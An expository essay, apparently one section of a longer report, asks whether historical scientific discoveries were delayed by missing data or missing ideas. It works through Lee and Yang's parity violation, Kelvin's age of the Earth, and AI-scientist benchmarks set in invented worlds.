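Testing a model on a present-day discovery would avoid leakage, but the result would be harder to grade. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, which he had worked on extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim found problems that he blamed on the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Examiners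 know the right answer for general relativity, but Science 2.0 points out that no experimental evidence favours any existing theory of quantum gravity.

### Experiments in invented worlds

Another way to prevent a model from remembering the answer is to invent the laws it has to find. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) wrote *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* on behalf of ARIA, a British agency that funds research. They built a system called Albert, which divides a scientist's work among several AI agents. One makes first observations, another proposes hypotheses, a third operates the instruments, and others manage the project and keep its records.

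ARIA (2026) describes placing Albert in five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has hidden laws unlike those on Earth, so a model cannot succeed by recalling a textbook. The researchers compared leading models by running Albert with each of them.

Albert can choose its own experiments, whereas a model with a 1911 cutoff has only the record it was given. If Albert cannot decide between two laws, it can look for a measurement that would distinguish them. But the designers have to write each world's laws in advance and decide what its instruments measure. ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) says that the worlds test how a system searches for rules but do not show that it could make a discovery in a real laboratory.

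Other researchers have tested eleven leading models in simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. Some worlds had forces that faded unusually quickly with distance, and others contained invisible particles. The models could release test particles, watch where they went and plan further experiments. Each model then had to explain the law in words and write a program that predicted the motion. The best of them passed in only about half the worlds, even though they could collect new data whenever they needed it.

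## Cases where the existing record could not decide

In 1956 the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang looked for experiments that had tested parity, a symmetry between left and right that nearly everyone believed in, and found none that tested it for the weak nuclear force. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the Earth's age from the heat in its crust, but the Earth is more than 40 times as old as he calculated. The measurements then available could not establish whether the weak force obeys parity or how old the Earth is, but only Lee and Yang realised this at the time.

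### Two particles or one

The four forces are gravity; electromagnetism; the strong force, which holds nuclei together; and the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Physicists believed that all four obey mirror symmetry, also known as parity conservation, which means that the mirror image of any natural process should happen as often as the process itself.

In quantum mechanics, parity is a number, +1 or −1, that shows whether a wave function keeps or changes its sign on reflection. If mirror symmetry holds, the total parity is the same before and after a decay. In the early 1950s, two particles, the θ and the τ, puzzled physicists. They had the same mass and lifetime, but the θ decayed into two pions and the τ into three. A pion has parity −1, so in the simplest case, with no orbital motion, two pions have a parity of (−1)² = +1 and three have (−1)³ = −1. One particle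 could not decay in both ways unless the weak force broke mirror symmetry.

The alternative was that two different particles happened to match. Earlier in 1956, Lee and Yang had themselves suggested that some particles come in such pairs. They thought the puzzle was a good reason to check the evidence for mirror symmetry, but that too little was known about these particles to treat it as proof that the symmetry fails.

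### Why the old experiments were no test

In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, Lee and Yang (1956) found good evidence that the strong and electromagnetic forces obey mirror symmetry. Most of the data on the weak force came from beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron and a neutrino. Physicists had done many experiments on beta decay, but none had measured a quantity that changes sign in a mirror.

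If a top spins on an upright axis beside a wall mirror, its image spins the other way but is still upright. Similarly, if a nucleus emits an electron upwards, the electron in the mirror also goes up, but the nucleus spins in reverse. So if nuclei emit more electrons towards one end of their spin axis than the other, the process and its mirror image do not happen equally often. To detect this, an experimenter has to know both the electron's direction and the direction of the nucleus's spin.

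In simplified form, let C be the strength of the part of the weak force that respects mirror symmetry and C′ the strength of a part that breaks it. If the nuclei all spin the same way, the number of electrons emitted at an angle θ to the spin is proportional to:

1 + α cos θ

Here α is proportional to C × C′. Earlier experimenters had measured electron energies and the angles between the electron and either the neutrino or a gamma ray. These quantities look the same in a mirror, and their predicted values depend only on C² + C′². That sum is 1 in a theory with C = 1 and C′ = 0, and also in a theory with C and C′ both equal to 0.707. The likelihood ratio between the two theories was therefore 1 for all these measurements, although C × C′ is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

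### Cobalt and muons

Lee and Yang proposed measuring the electrons from aligned cobalt-60 nuclei. Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University did this with four physicists at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957), in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, describe the method:

1. They grew a crystal layer containing cobalt-60, about 0.05 millimetres thick, on top of another crystal. A thicker layer would have trapped many of the electrons.
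2. They cooled the crystal, to about 0.003 kelvin according to NIST's *The Reversal of Parity Law in Nuclear Physics*, and lined up the nuclear spins with a magnetic field. At higher temperatures, heat would have scrambled the spins.
3. A detector 2 centimetres above the cobalt counted electrons, while two others used gamma rays to measure how well the nuclei were aligned.
4. They repeated the measurement with the field reversed, which turned the nuclei the other way up.

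The detector counted roughly a fifth more electrons when the spins pointed away from it than when the cobalt was warm, and roughly a fifth fewer when they pointed towards it. The difference faded over about six minutes as the crystal warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment. Wu and her colleagues also tested cobalt solution dried on a plastic disc, where it did not get cold enough to align, and found no large asymmetry, so the effect did not come from the magnetic field steering the electrons. They had to align the nuclei and reverse their spins to find the asymmetry, because watching unaligned cobalt for longer could not have revealed it.

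Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich heard of Wu's early results and tested another weak decay. A pion decays into a muon, which then decays into an electron and two neutrinos. If both decays break mirror symmetry, the muons emerge with their spins aligned along their direction of travel, and they emit more electrons one way than the other. They stopped muons in a block of carbon and turned their spins with a magnetic coil. The electron count rose and fell as the spins turned, giving an asymmetry α of about −1/3. The θ and the τ were the same particle, now known as the kaon.

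Many leading physicists had expected the opposite result. Two days before news of Wu's first data reached him, Wolfgang Pauli wrote that he did not believe "that the Lord is a weak left-hander", according to APS's *October 1956* (2022). Richard Feynman bet against Lee and Yang's suggestion and thought the true odds against it were a million to one or more, according to *The Violation of Parity Conservation* by the historian of physics Allan Franklin (2005). The beta-decay data favoured neither side, so this confidence came from mirror symmetry's appeal and its success elsewhere. Overcoming that confidence took strong evidence. Jerome Friedman and Valentine Telegdi also found the muon asymmetry, at four standard deviations. A result of that strength can favour a rival theory by at most about 3,000 to 1, which on its own would not have overcome odds of a million to one. Wu's and Garwin's results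 were much stronger.

### The asymmetry of 1928

Lee and Yang's survey had missed a 1928 experiment by Richard Cox, Charles McIlwraith and Bernard Kurrelmeyer that probably showed the weak force breaking mirror symmetry. The three physicists were looking for evidence that electron waves have a direction of vibration, as light does. They bounced electrons emitted by radium off two gold targets in turn, each time at a right angle, and found that more went to one side than the other.

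The modern explanation is that electrons from beta decay mostly have spins that point opposite to their direction of travel. After the first bounce, the spin points partly sideways, and the second bounce sends more electrons to one side. Cox and his colleagues noted that their two detector positions differed as right-handed axes differ from left-handed ones. But Kurrelmeyer recalled that "none of us were theoreticians", and Eugene Wigner had introduced parity into quantum mechanics only in 1927.

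Their results were also erratic, and some runs showed no asymmetry. Cox's student Carl Chase found that the Geiger counters were less sensitive to fast electrons, which show the effect most strongly. He replaced them with another kind of detector and saw the asymmetry in almost every reading.

Other physicists did not follow this up. In 1929 Nevill Mott used Paul Dirac's theory of the electron to predict a different asymmetry, between forward and backward scattering, and physicists spent the 1930s trying to confirm it. Some experimenters also replaced the radium with a hot filament, whose electrons have no preferred spin because they do not come from a weak decay. The sideways effect vanished, which made the earlier result look like a mistake. To someone who suspected the weak force, the difference between the two sources would have been an important clue.

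Another difficulty is that Cox and Chase both reported more electrons on the wrong side. Lee Grodzins, who recognised the importance of their work after 1957, thought Cox had mislabelled his angles. Franklin agrees, and reports that Cox eventually did too. A bias in the equipment could also have produced an asymmetry in either direction, but it would have had to persist through frequent replacement of the counters and Chase's change of detector. Mislabelling is the more likely explanation, but a reader in 1956 would have needed a new experiment to be sure.

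### Kelvin's cooling Earth

Miners had long known that rock gets hotter with depth, which means that heat is escaping from the Earth. Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), used this to estimate how long ago the Earth solidified. He treated it as a solid that began at one high temperature throughout and whose surface suddenly became cool and stayed cool. Joseph Fourier had worked out how heat spreads through such a solid:

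∂T/∂t = κ ∂²T/∂x²

Here T is the temperature at depth x and time t, and κ measures how quickly temperature differences spread through the rock. If the rock starts V degrees hotter than the surface, the solution gives a temperature gradient at the surface, G, of:

G = V / √(πκt)

The gradient falls as the cooled layer thickens. Solving for the age gives t = V²/(πκG²). Thomson's values were:

1. V = 7,000°F, roughly the temperature at which he supposed rock melts.
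2. κ = 400 square feet a year, from measurements of rocks near Edinburgh.
3. G = 1°F for every 50 feet of depth, a rough average of measurements around the world.

William Thomson estimated the Earth's age by calculating how long it would have taken to cool from a molten state. He assumed an initial temperature of 7,000°F, a present temperature gradient near the surface of 1°F per 50 feet, and a thermal diffusivity for rock of 400 square feet per year. These values give an age of 7,000² × 50² / (400π), or about 97 million years. Thomson gave 98 million, with limits of 20 million and 400 million because the gradient and the properties of rock were uncertain. The estimate was awkward for Darwin, whose theory needed a long timescale.

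The calculation depended on several assumptions:

- Heat moves through the Earth only by conduction, because the interior is rigid.
- The rock has the same thermal properties at every depth.
- The Earth has no continuing source of heat.
- It started at a uniform temperature, and its surface cooled quickly.

Thomson defended the last of these well, pointing out that a lava crust is cool enough to walk on within weeks. He thought a chemical source of heat at great depth was "extremely improbable" but not impossible. He had also calculated that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than about 100 million years if its energy came from gravity. The agreement reassured him, but both calculations assumed no unknown source of energy, so they were not fully independent.

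Better data made Kelvin's estimate less accurate. By 1895 experiments had shown that a typical basalt melts at about 1,200°C, less than a third of the figure he had used. Because the estimated age depends on the square of the melting temperature, this change alone would have cut the estimate to about 10 million years. The American geologist Clarence King allowed for the effect of pressure on melting and arrived at 24 million years, a figure Kelvin largely accepted in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895).

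### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, published an objection in 1895. He doubted that Kelvin had made a mistake in the mathematics, so he examined the assumptions. If heat moves more easily in the deep interior than near the surface, the whole interior can supply heat, and the temperature gradient at the surface stays steep for much longer. Perry suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better, and that the interior might be partly fluid and carry heat upwards by convection.

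His simplest model has a solid lid of thickness L over a well-stirred interior. The interior's temperature then falls exponentially, and after a time RL/3κ, where R is the Earth's radius, it has dropped to 37 per cent of its starting value. With a lid 50 kilometres thick, this takes about 3.4 billion years. The table compares the two models, using the modern values in England, Molnar and Richter (2007), *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth*. The figures are heat flows at the surface in milliwatts per square metre, without any radioactive heat:

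| Time since the start | Kelvin's solid Earth | Perry's Earth with a 50 km lid |
|---|---|---|
| 24 million years | 80 | 77 |
| 100 million years | 39 | 76 |
| 1 billion years | 12 | 58 |
| 2 billion years | 9 | 43 |
| 4.5 billion years | 6 | 21 |

A model of the Earth's cooling has to match today's measured heat flow, which ranges from 40 to 80. Kelvin's model fits that range only if the Earth is less than about 100 million years old. Perry's model fits it at both 24 million and 2 billion years, so under his model the measured heat flow does little to decide between those ages.

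Kelvin replied with new measurements showing that rock does not conduct better when hot. This answered one of Perry's suggestions, but not convection. Kelvin thought he had ruled out a fluid interior, because the tides showed that the Earth is as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might resist tides lasting hours and still flow over much longer periods, since "10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great". Kelvin himself used to demonstrate this behaviour with bullets that took months to sink through shoemaker's wax.

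Perry needed no new observations for this argument, because the evidence he cited, faults in rocks and mine passages that slowly close up, was already familiar. But he had shown only that the Earth could be billions of years old, not how old it was.

### Radioactive heat and radioactive clocks

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that it releases heat. England, Molnar and Richter argue that leaving out this heat was not why Kelvin was wrong, although many accounts say it was. They argue that adding it to his rigid Earth hardly changes the answer, because conduction is so slow that in 100 million years only heat from roughly the outer 100 kilometres can reach the surface. If radioactive material is spread evenly through the mantle, the extra heat flow after that time is only 1.3 milliwatts per square metre, added to the 39 in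 the table.

Their argument convincingly explains Kelvin's error. But radioactive heat still matters in the real Earth, because convection can bring it up from the whole mantle. England, Molnar and Richter put the total at the equivalent of 40 milliwatts per square metre. Without this heat, the lid model in the table would fall well below the measured range after 4.5 billion years.

Radioactivity also provided a clock. Uranium-238 turns into lead-206, with half of it decaying every 4.47 billion years. If a mineral contained no lead when it formed and has lost none since, its age is:

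t = 4.47 billion years × log₂(1 + lead/uranium)

A mineral with one atom of this lead for every four of uranium is therefore 4.47 × log₂(1.25), or 1.4, billion years old. Within a few years of the first such measurements, physicists had dated some rocks at up to 2 billion years old. In 1956 the American geochemist Clair Patterson compared the lead isotopes in several meteorites, which formed at about the same time as the Earth, and calculated an age of 4.55 billion years. Kelvin could not have calculated this age from underground temperatures, even if he had fully understood convection.

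### Checking what the data could show

Kelvin varied the numbers in his formula but always assumed a rigid Earth, so his limits of 20 and 400 million years allowed for errors in measurement but not for an error in the model. Lee and Yang avoided this mistake by calculating what the existing measurements would have looked like if the accepted assumption were false. Perry did the same for the temperature gradient.

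Lee and Yang had an easier task than Kelvin. The theory of beta decay already listed the possible forms of the weak force, and they could add the ones that break mirror symmetry and work out the consequences. In 1862 nobody could do a comparable calculation for slowly flowing rock, and full calculations of mantle convection required computers. By 1895, though, Perry had given Kelvin a simple version that was good enough to show the problem.

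People who distrusted Kelvin could also get the Earth's age wrong. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that geological history might well have lasted 10 billion years, and that he himself could not suggest a limit. According to American Scientist (2007), geologists' estimates at the time were as wrong as Kelvin's, and often more so.

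## Whether discoveries were delayed by missing data or missing ideas

Balmer found his formula for the hydrogen lines 17 years after Ångström published the measurements. This delay was idea-limited, because sufficient data were already available. Bohr explained the formula two years after Rutherford discovered the nucleus. Bohr's delay was data-limited and ended because new observations arrived. A delay is idea-limited if a better reasoner with the same record would have made the discovery sooner, and data-limited otherwise.

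Two other causes of delay are harder to classify. Sometimes the mathematics is missing. Clairaut needed a longer calculation, not new observations, to explain the motion of the Moon's orbit. In other cases the data exist, but the people who could use them never see them. Saha knew which stellar spectra he needed but could not get access to them, and better reasoning would not have helped.

The answer also depends on whether the data need to suggest a theory or establish it. By 1798, breeders and Malthus had published enough to suggest natural selection, but far from enough to establish it.

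### Simultaneous discovery

If several people make the same discovery soon after new data appear, missing data had probably delayed it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. He thought this was true even of discoveries with only one known discoverer. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, many of whose unpublished results other scientists later found for themselves.

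But people can share more than data. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) points out that new technology can put a discovery within several people's reach, and that half-formed ideas also spread through a field as gossip. Darwin and Wallace had collected specimens on different continents, but both had read Malthus and Lyell.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gave chance the main role in a 2004 book. In his view, scientists combine ideas partly at random, while logic, genius and the spirit of the times make some combinations more likely. In the simplest chance model, many researchers each have a small probability of making a given discovery. If the average number of discoverers is μ, the probability of exactly k is:

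P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 per cent have one and 26 per cent have two or more. Multiple discoveries are therefore common in the model, even though no discovery is inevitable and no new data arrive.

A short gap between rival discoveries is weaker evidence about what delayed them than it seems. Others usually stop looking once someone publishes, so two independent discoveries will nearly always be close together. The time from the data's arrival to the first discovery is more informative. At least five chemists found parts of the periodic law within a decade of the Karlsruhe meeting, which suggests they needed Cannizzaro's atomic weights.

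Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how common multiple discovery is, which lists of examples cannot show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, independent teams solved the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases.

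Clancy then estimates how likely an idea is to stay unpublished for 20 years if the researcher working on it gives up. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, that likelihood is between 54 and 67 per cent. Important problems attract more people, and if the annual chance is 10 per cent, the likelihood falls to 12 per cent. He concludes that the ideas most easily lost are those whose importance is clear only afterwards. These figures assume that the annual chance stays constant, which nobody has been able to check directly.

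Mathematics provides a cleaner comparison because mathematicians don't need observations, so missing data can't explain their delays. After the Cold War, Persi Diaconis of Harvard found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

More recent studies have used computers to search for multiple discoveries. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 12,564 influential papers that later authors tended to cite instead of earlier work. They treated papers that had displaced the same earlier paper as versions of one discovery. A few discoveries had far more versions than the simple chance model predicts, though a chance model could reproduce this if some problems attracted many more researchers than others.

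Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their measure is too loose to show it. One of their examples pairs Watson and Crick with Franklin and Gosling, but Franklin had not worked out the base pairs. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) has a similar problem. Of 80 papers checked, 64 counted as simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of those were cases where the same researchers had spread one finding over several publications.

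### Premature and neglected results

When scientists ignore a published result for decades, the delay looks like a failure of ideas. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (Scientific American, 1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if its implications cannot be connected to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA can transfer an inherited trait between bacteria.

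Biologists had reason to hesitate over Avery's result, since many believed that DNA contained its four bases in equal proportions, which seemed to make it too repetitive to carry genetic information. Chargaff's measurements later showed that the proportions vary between species, so missing data was part of the obstacle. Some writers denied that biologists had neglected Avery. Pirie (1972), in *Avery in Retrospect*, wrote that many had quickly seen the significance of his work, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote an unpublished *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*.

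Citation counts allow a wider search for neglected work. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for papers that had received at most one citation a year for a decade and then suddenly became popular. Of about a million papers published in 1988, 41 were neglected for a decade and then received 21 to 30 citations in the next four years, and only 7 received more.

Nobody else cited Larry Romans's 1986 paper on supergravity for ten years. Joseph Polchinski independently found the same phenomenon in 1995, and only then did a colleague remember Romans's paper, so it had not helped anyone reach the result sooner.

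Van Raan had to choose how long a paper must go unnoticed. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided this with a score for every paper. They draw a straight line from its citations in its first year to those in its best year, t_m. If ℓ_t is the height of the line in year t and c_t is the actual number of citations, the score is:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to t_m

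A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper that has no citations until it receives 20 in its tenth year scores 90, the sum of its yearly shortfalls (2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18) from a straight line rising by 2 citations a year.

Ke and colleagues studied 22 million papers and found no clear boundary between neglected papers and ordinary ones. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, which became popular in 2002, had the highest score for delayed recognition, at 11,600. About 80 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This suggests that researchers found new uses for many of these papers, rather than that earlier readers had missed their importance.

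Late citation can have other causes too. *Kissed by a prince* (Physics Today, 2015) notes that some physics papers revived only after experimental techniques had improved. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, points out that chance alone could cause some papers to be cited late. Citations also measure recognition badly. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics received one of the 15 highest scores, although Bohr had published a reply to it within months.

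### The cases compared

The table applies the test to the main historical cases. The second column gives the date by which the necessary observations existed. "Connection" means the data existed but had not reached someone who could use them. The word in brackets gives the confidence in each verdict.

| Discovery | Data | Theory or finding | What arrived in between | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
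| The Earth's motion | 1725–28 | 1543 | More accurate telescopes | Data (high) |
| Mars's elliptical orbit | 1597 | 1605 | Kepler's access to the record, and his solar force | Ideas (medium) |
| Kepler's third law | 1543, roughly | 1618 | Better distances | Ideas (medium) |
| Inverse-square gravity | 1671 | 1684–87 | Proof for elliptical orbits | Mathematics (medium) |
| The Moon's advancing orbit | Before 1687 | 1749 | A fuller calculation | Mathematics (high) |
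| Periodic law | 1858–60 | 1862–69 | Wider use of the new atomic weights | Data (medium) |
| Atomic number | 1913 | 1913 | Nothing | Data (high) |
| Natural selection | 1798, enough to suggest it | 1831, 1838, 1858 | Lyell's geology, Darwin's specimens | Ideas (medium) |
| Mendel's ratios | 1863 | 1866 | Mendel's analysis | Data (low) |
| Recognition of Mendel | 1866 | 1900 | New crosses with similar results | Connection (medium) |
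| Double helix | 1952 | 1953 | Correct forms of the bases | Data (medium) |
| Linear B | 1939 | 1952 | Publication of the Pylos tablets | Connection (medium) |
| Linear A | Not yet | None | | Data (medium) |
| Sodium in the Sun | 1859 | 1859 | Nothing | Data (medium) |
| Abundant hydrogen in stars | About 1920 | 1925 | Payne's access to Harvard's spectra | Connection (medium) |
| Balmer's formula | 1868 | 1885 | Nothing he needed | Ideas (high) |
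| Bohr's atom | 1911 | 1913 | Bohr's attention to spectra | Data (high) |
| Quantum mechanics | 1923 | 1925–26 | A theory without orbits | Ideas (medium) |
| Cosmic microwave background | 1941, in part | 1948, recognised 1965 | Penzias and Wilson's measurement | Connection (medium) |
| Neptune in Galileo's notebooks | 1613 | 1979 | Neptune's discovery and orbit | Connection (high) |
| Changed vent on Venus | 1991 | 2023 | Computers that could load the images | Connection (medium) |
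| First fast radio burst | 2001 | 2007 | A search for single pulses | Ideas (medium) |
| Fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome | Before 1986 | 1986 | A search across two literatures | Connection (high) |
| General relativity | 1859 | 1915 | Special relativity, the equivalence principle | Ideas (low) |
| Broken mirror symmetry | 1957 | 1956 | Cold, aligned cobalt | Data (high) |
| Flaw in Kelvin's cooling model | 1862 | 1895 | Perry's calculation | Ideas (high) |
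| The Earth's age | 1956 | 1956 | Nothing | Data (high) |

Data were the main limit in 10 of the 27 cases, ideas in 8, connection in 7 and mathematics in 2. Several of these classifications depend on the date from which the delay is counted. Cannizzaro worked out his atomic weights from a proposal Avogadro made in 1811, so chemists first lacked an idea and later lacked data. Mendel needed his counts to find the ratios, but anyone with a garden could have grown the peas decades earlier. The 1859 starting date for general relativity is that of Mercury's anomaly, which on its own pointed at least as strongly to an unseen planet.

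### Hindsight and missing failures

Someone who knows the answer also knows which part of the record to read. Swanson's two groups of articles contained about two million possible pairs, so picking out the right one takes about 21 bits of information (2²¹ is roughly 2.1 million). A historian who starts from the fish-oil connection already has that information. Similarly, McKellar's temperature for interstellar cyanogen stands out today because we now know what it meant.

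Computer demonstrations can have the same fault. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a LessWrong discussion, commenters objected to a program that had found physical laws, and one called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Its designers had programmed it to look for quantities that stay constant and had tested it on cases where that approach works.

In hindsight, discoveries seem to have been delayed by missing ideas more often than they were. Looking at what competent people did with the existing data before anyone knew the answer partly corrects for this. Doroshkevich and Novikov, for example, knew what radiation to look for and searched the published measurements, but still missed it.

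Historians are also more likely to record successes than confident mistakes. Suppose that scientists draw 100 bold theories from existing data and 10 are right. If historians mention 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, readers will think that such theories succeed half the time. Le Verrier correctly predicted Neptune, but he also predicted Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Nicholson made accurate calculations for an element that does not exist either.

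### What greater intelligence would change

Yudkowsky thinks that scientists use far more evidence than they need. In his essay *That Alien Message*, he writes that Einstein was "a million light-years" from using his observations efficiently. In the essay's main story, aliens send humanity a picture by making stars flicker, one bit a second for about a month and a half. After years of studying those 4,194,304 bits, physicists have narrowed their explanations of the world in the picture to two main theories.

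Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. By this measure, 20 bits could be enough to choose among a million equally likely theories, so he is right that most scientific records are large enough in principle. The harder requirement is that the bits be relevant, because bits unrelated to a question don't help answer it. Tycho's planetary tables, for example, were long but had no bearing on whether the Earth moves.

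The physicists in his story also rely heavily on new data. A second picture, ten years after the first, rules out one of the two theories, and a third requires a major change in the laws they had inferred.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else limits progress. He notes that cells and animals grow at their own pace, and that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists already have many theories and too little data to choose between them, so he doubts superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

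Amodei does not think a lack of data is always the obstacle. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year and could make them at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. He says it had been known since the 1980s and that people took another 25 years to realise it could be used this way. This overstates how much of the delay came from a missing idea, because in 1987 researchers had seen only unexplained repeats in bacterial DNA, and they did not show by experiment that these were part of an immune system until 2007.

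Yudkowsky and Amodei therefore disagree less than their best-known claims suggest. Yudkowsky describes how much an ideal reasoner could infer from existing observations, while Amodei describes how fast research could go when it needs new ones. Amodei also expects intelligence to overcome many obstacles over time, for example through new experiments in cell cultures that replace slow ones in animals.

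In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes cannot be sped up or avoided. This is a fair challenge to any fixed estimate of the delay, but collecting data faster would not remove the need to collect it. Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his definition of powerful AI, and he said in an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast that such systems were only a few years away.
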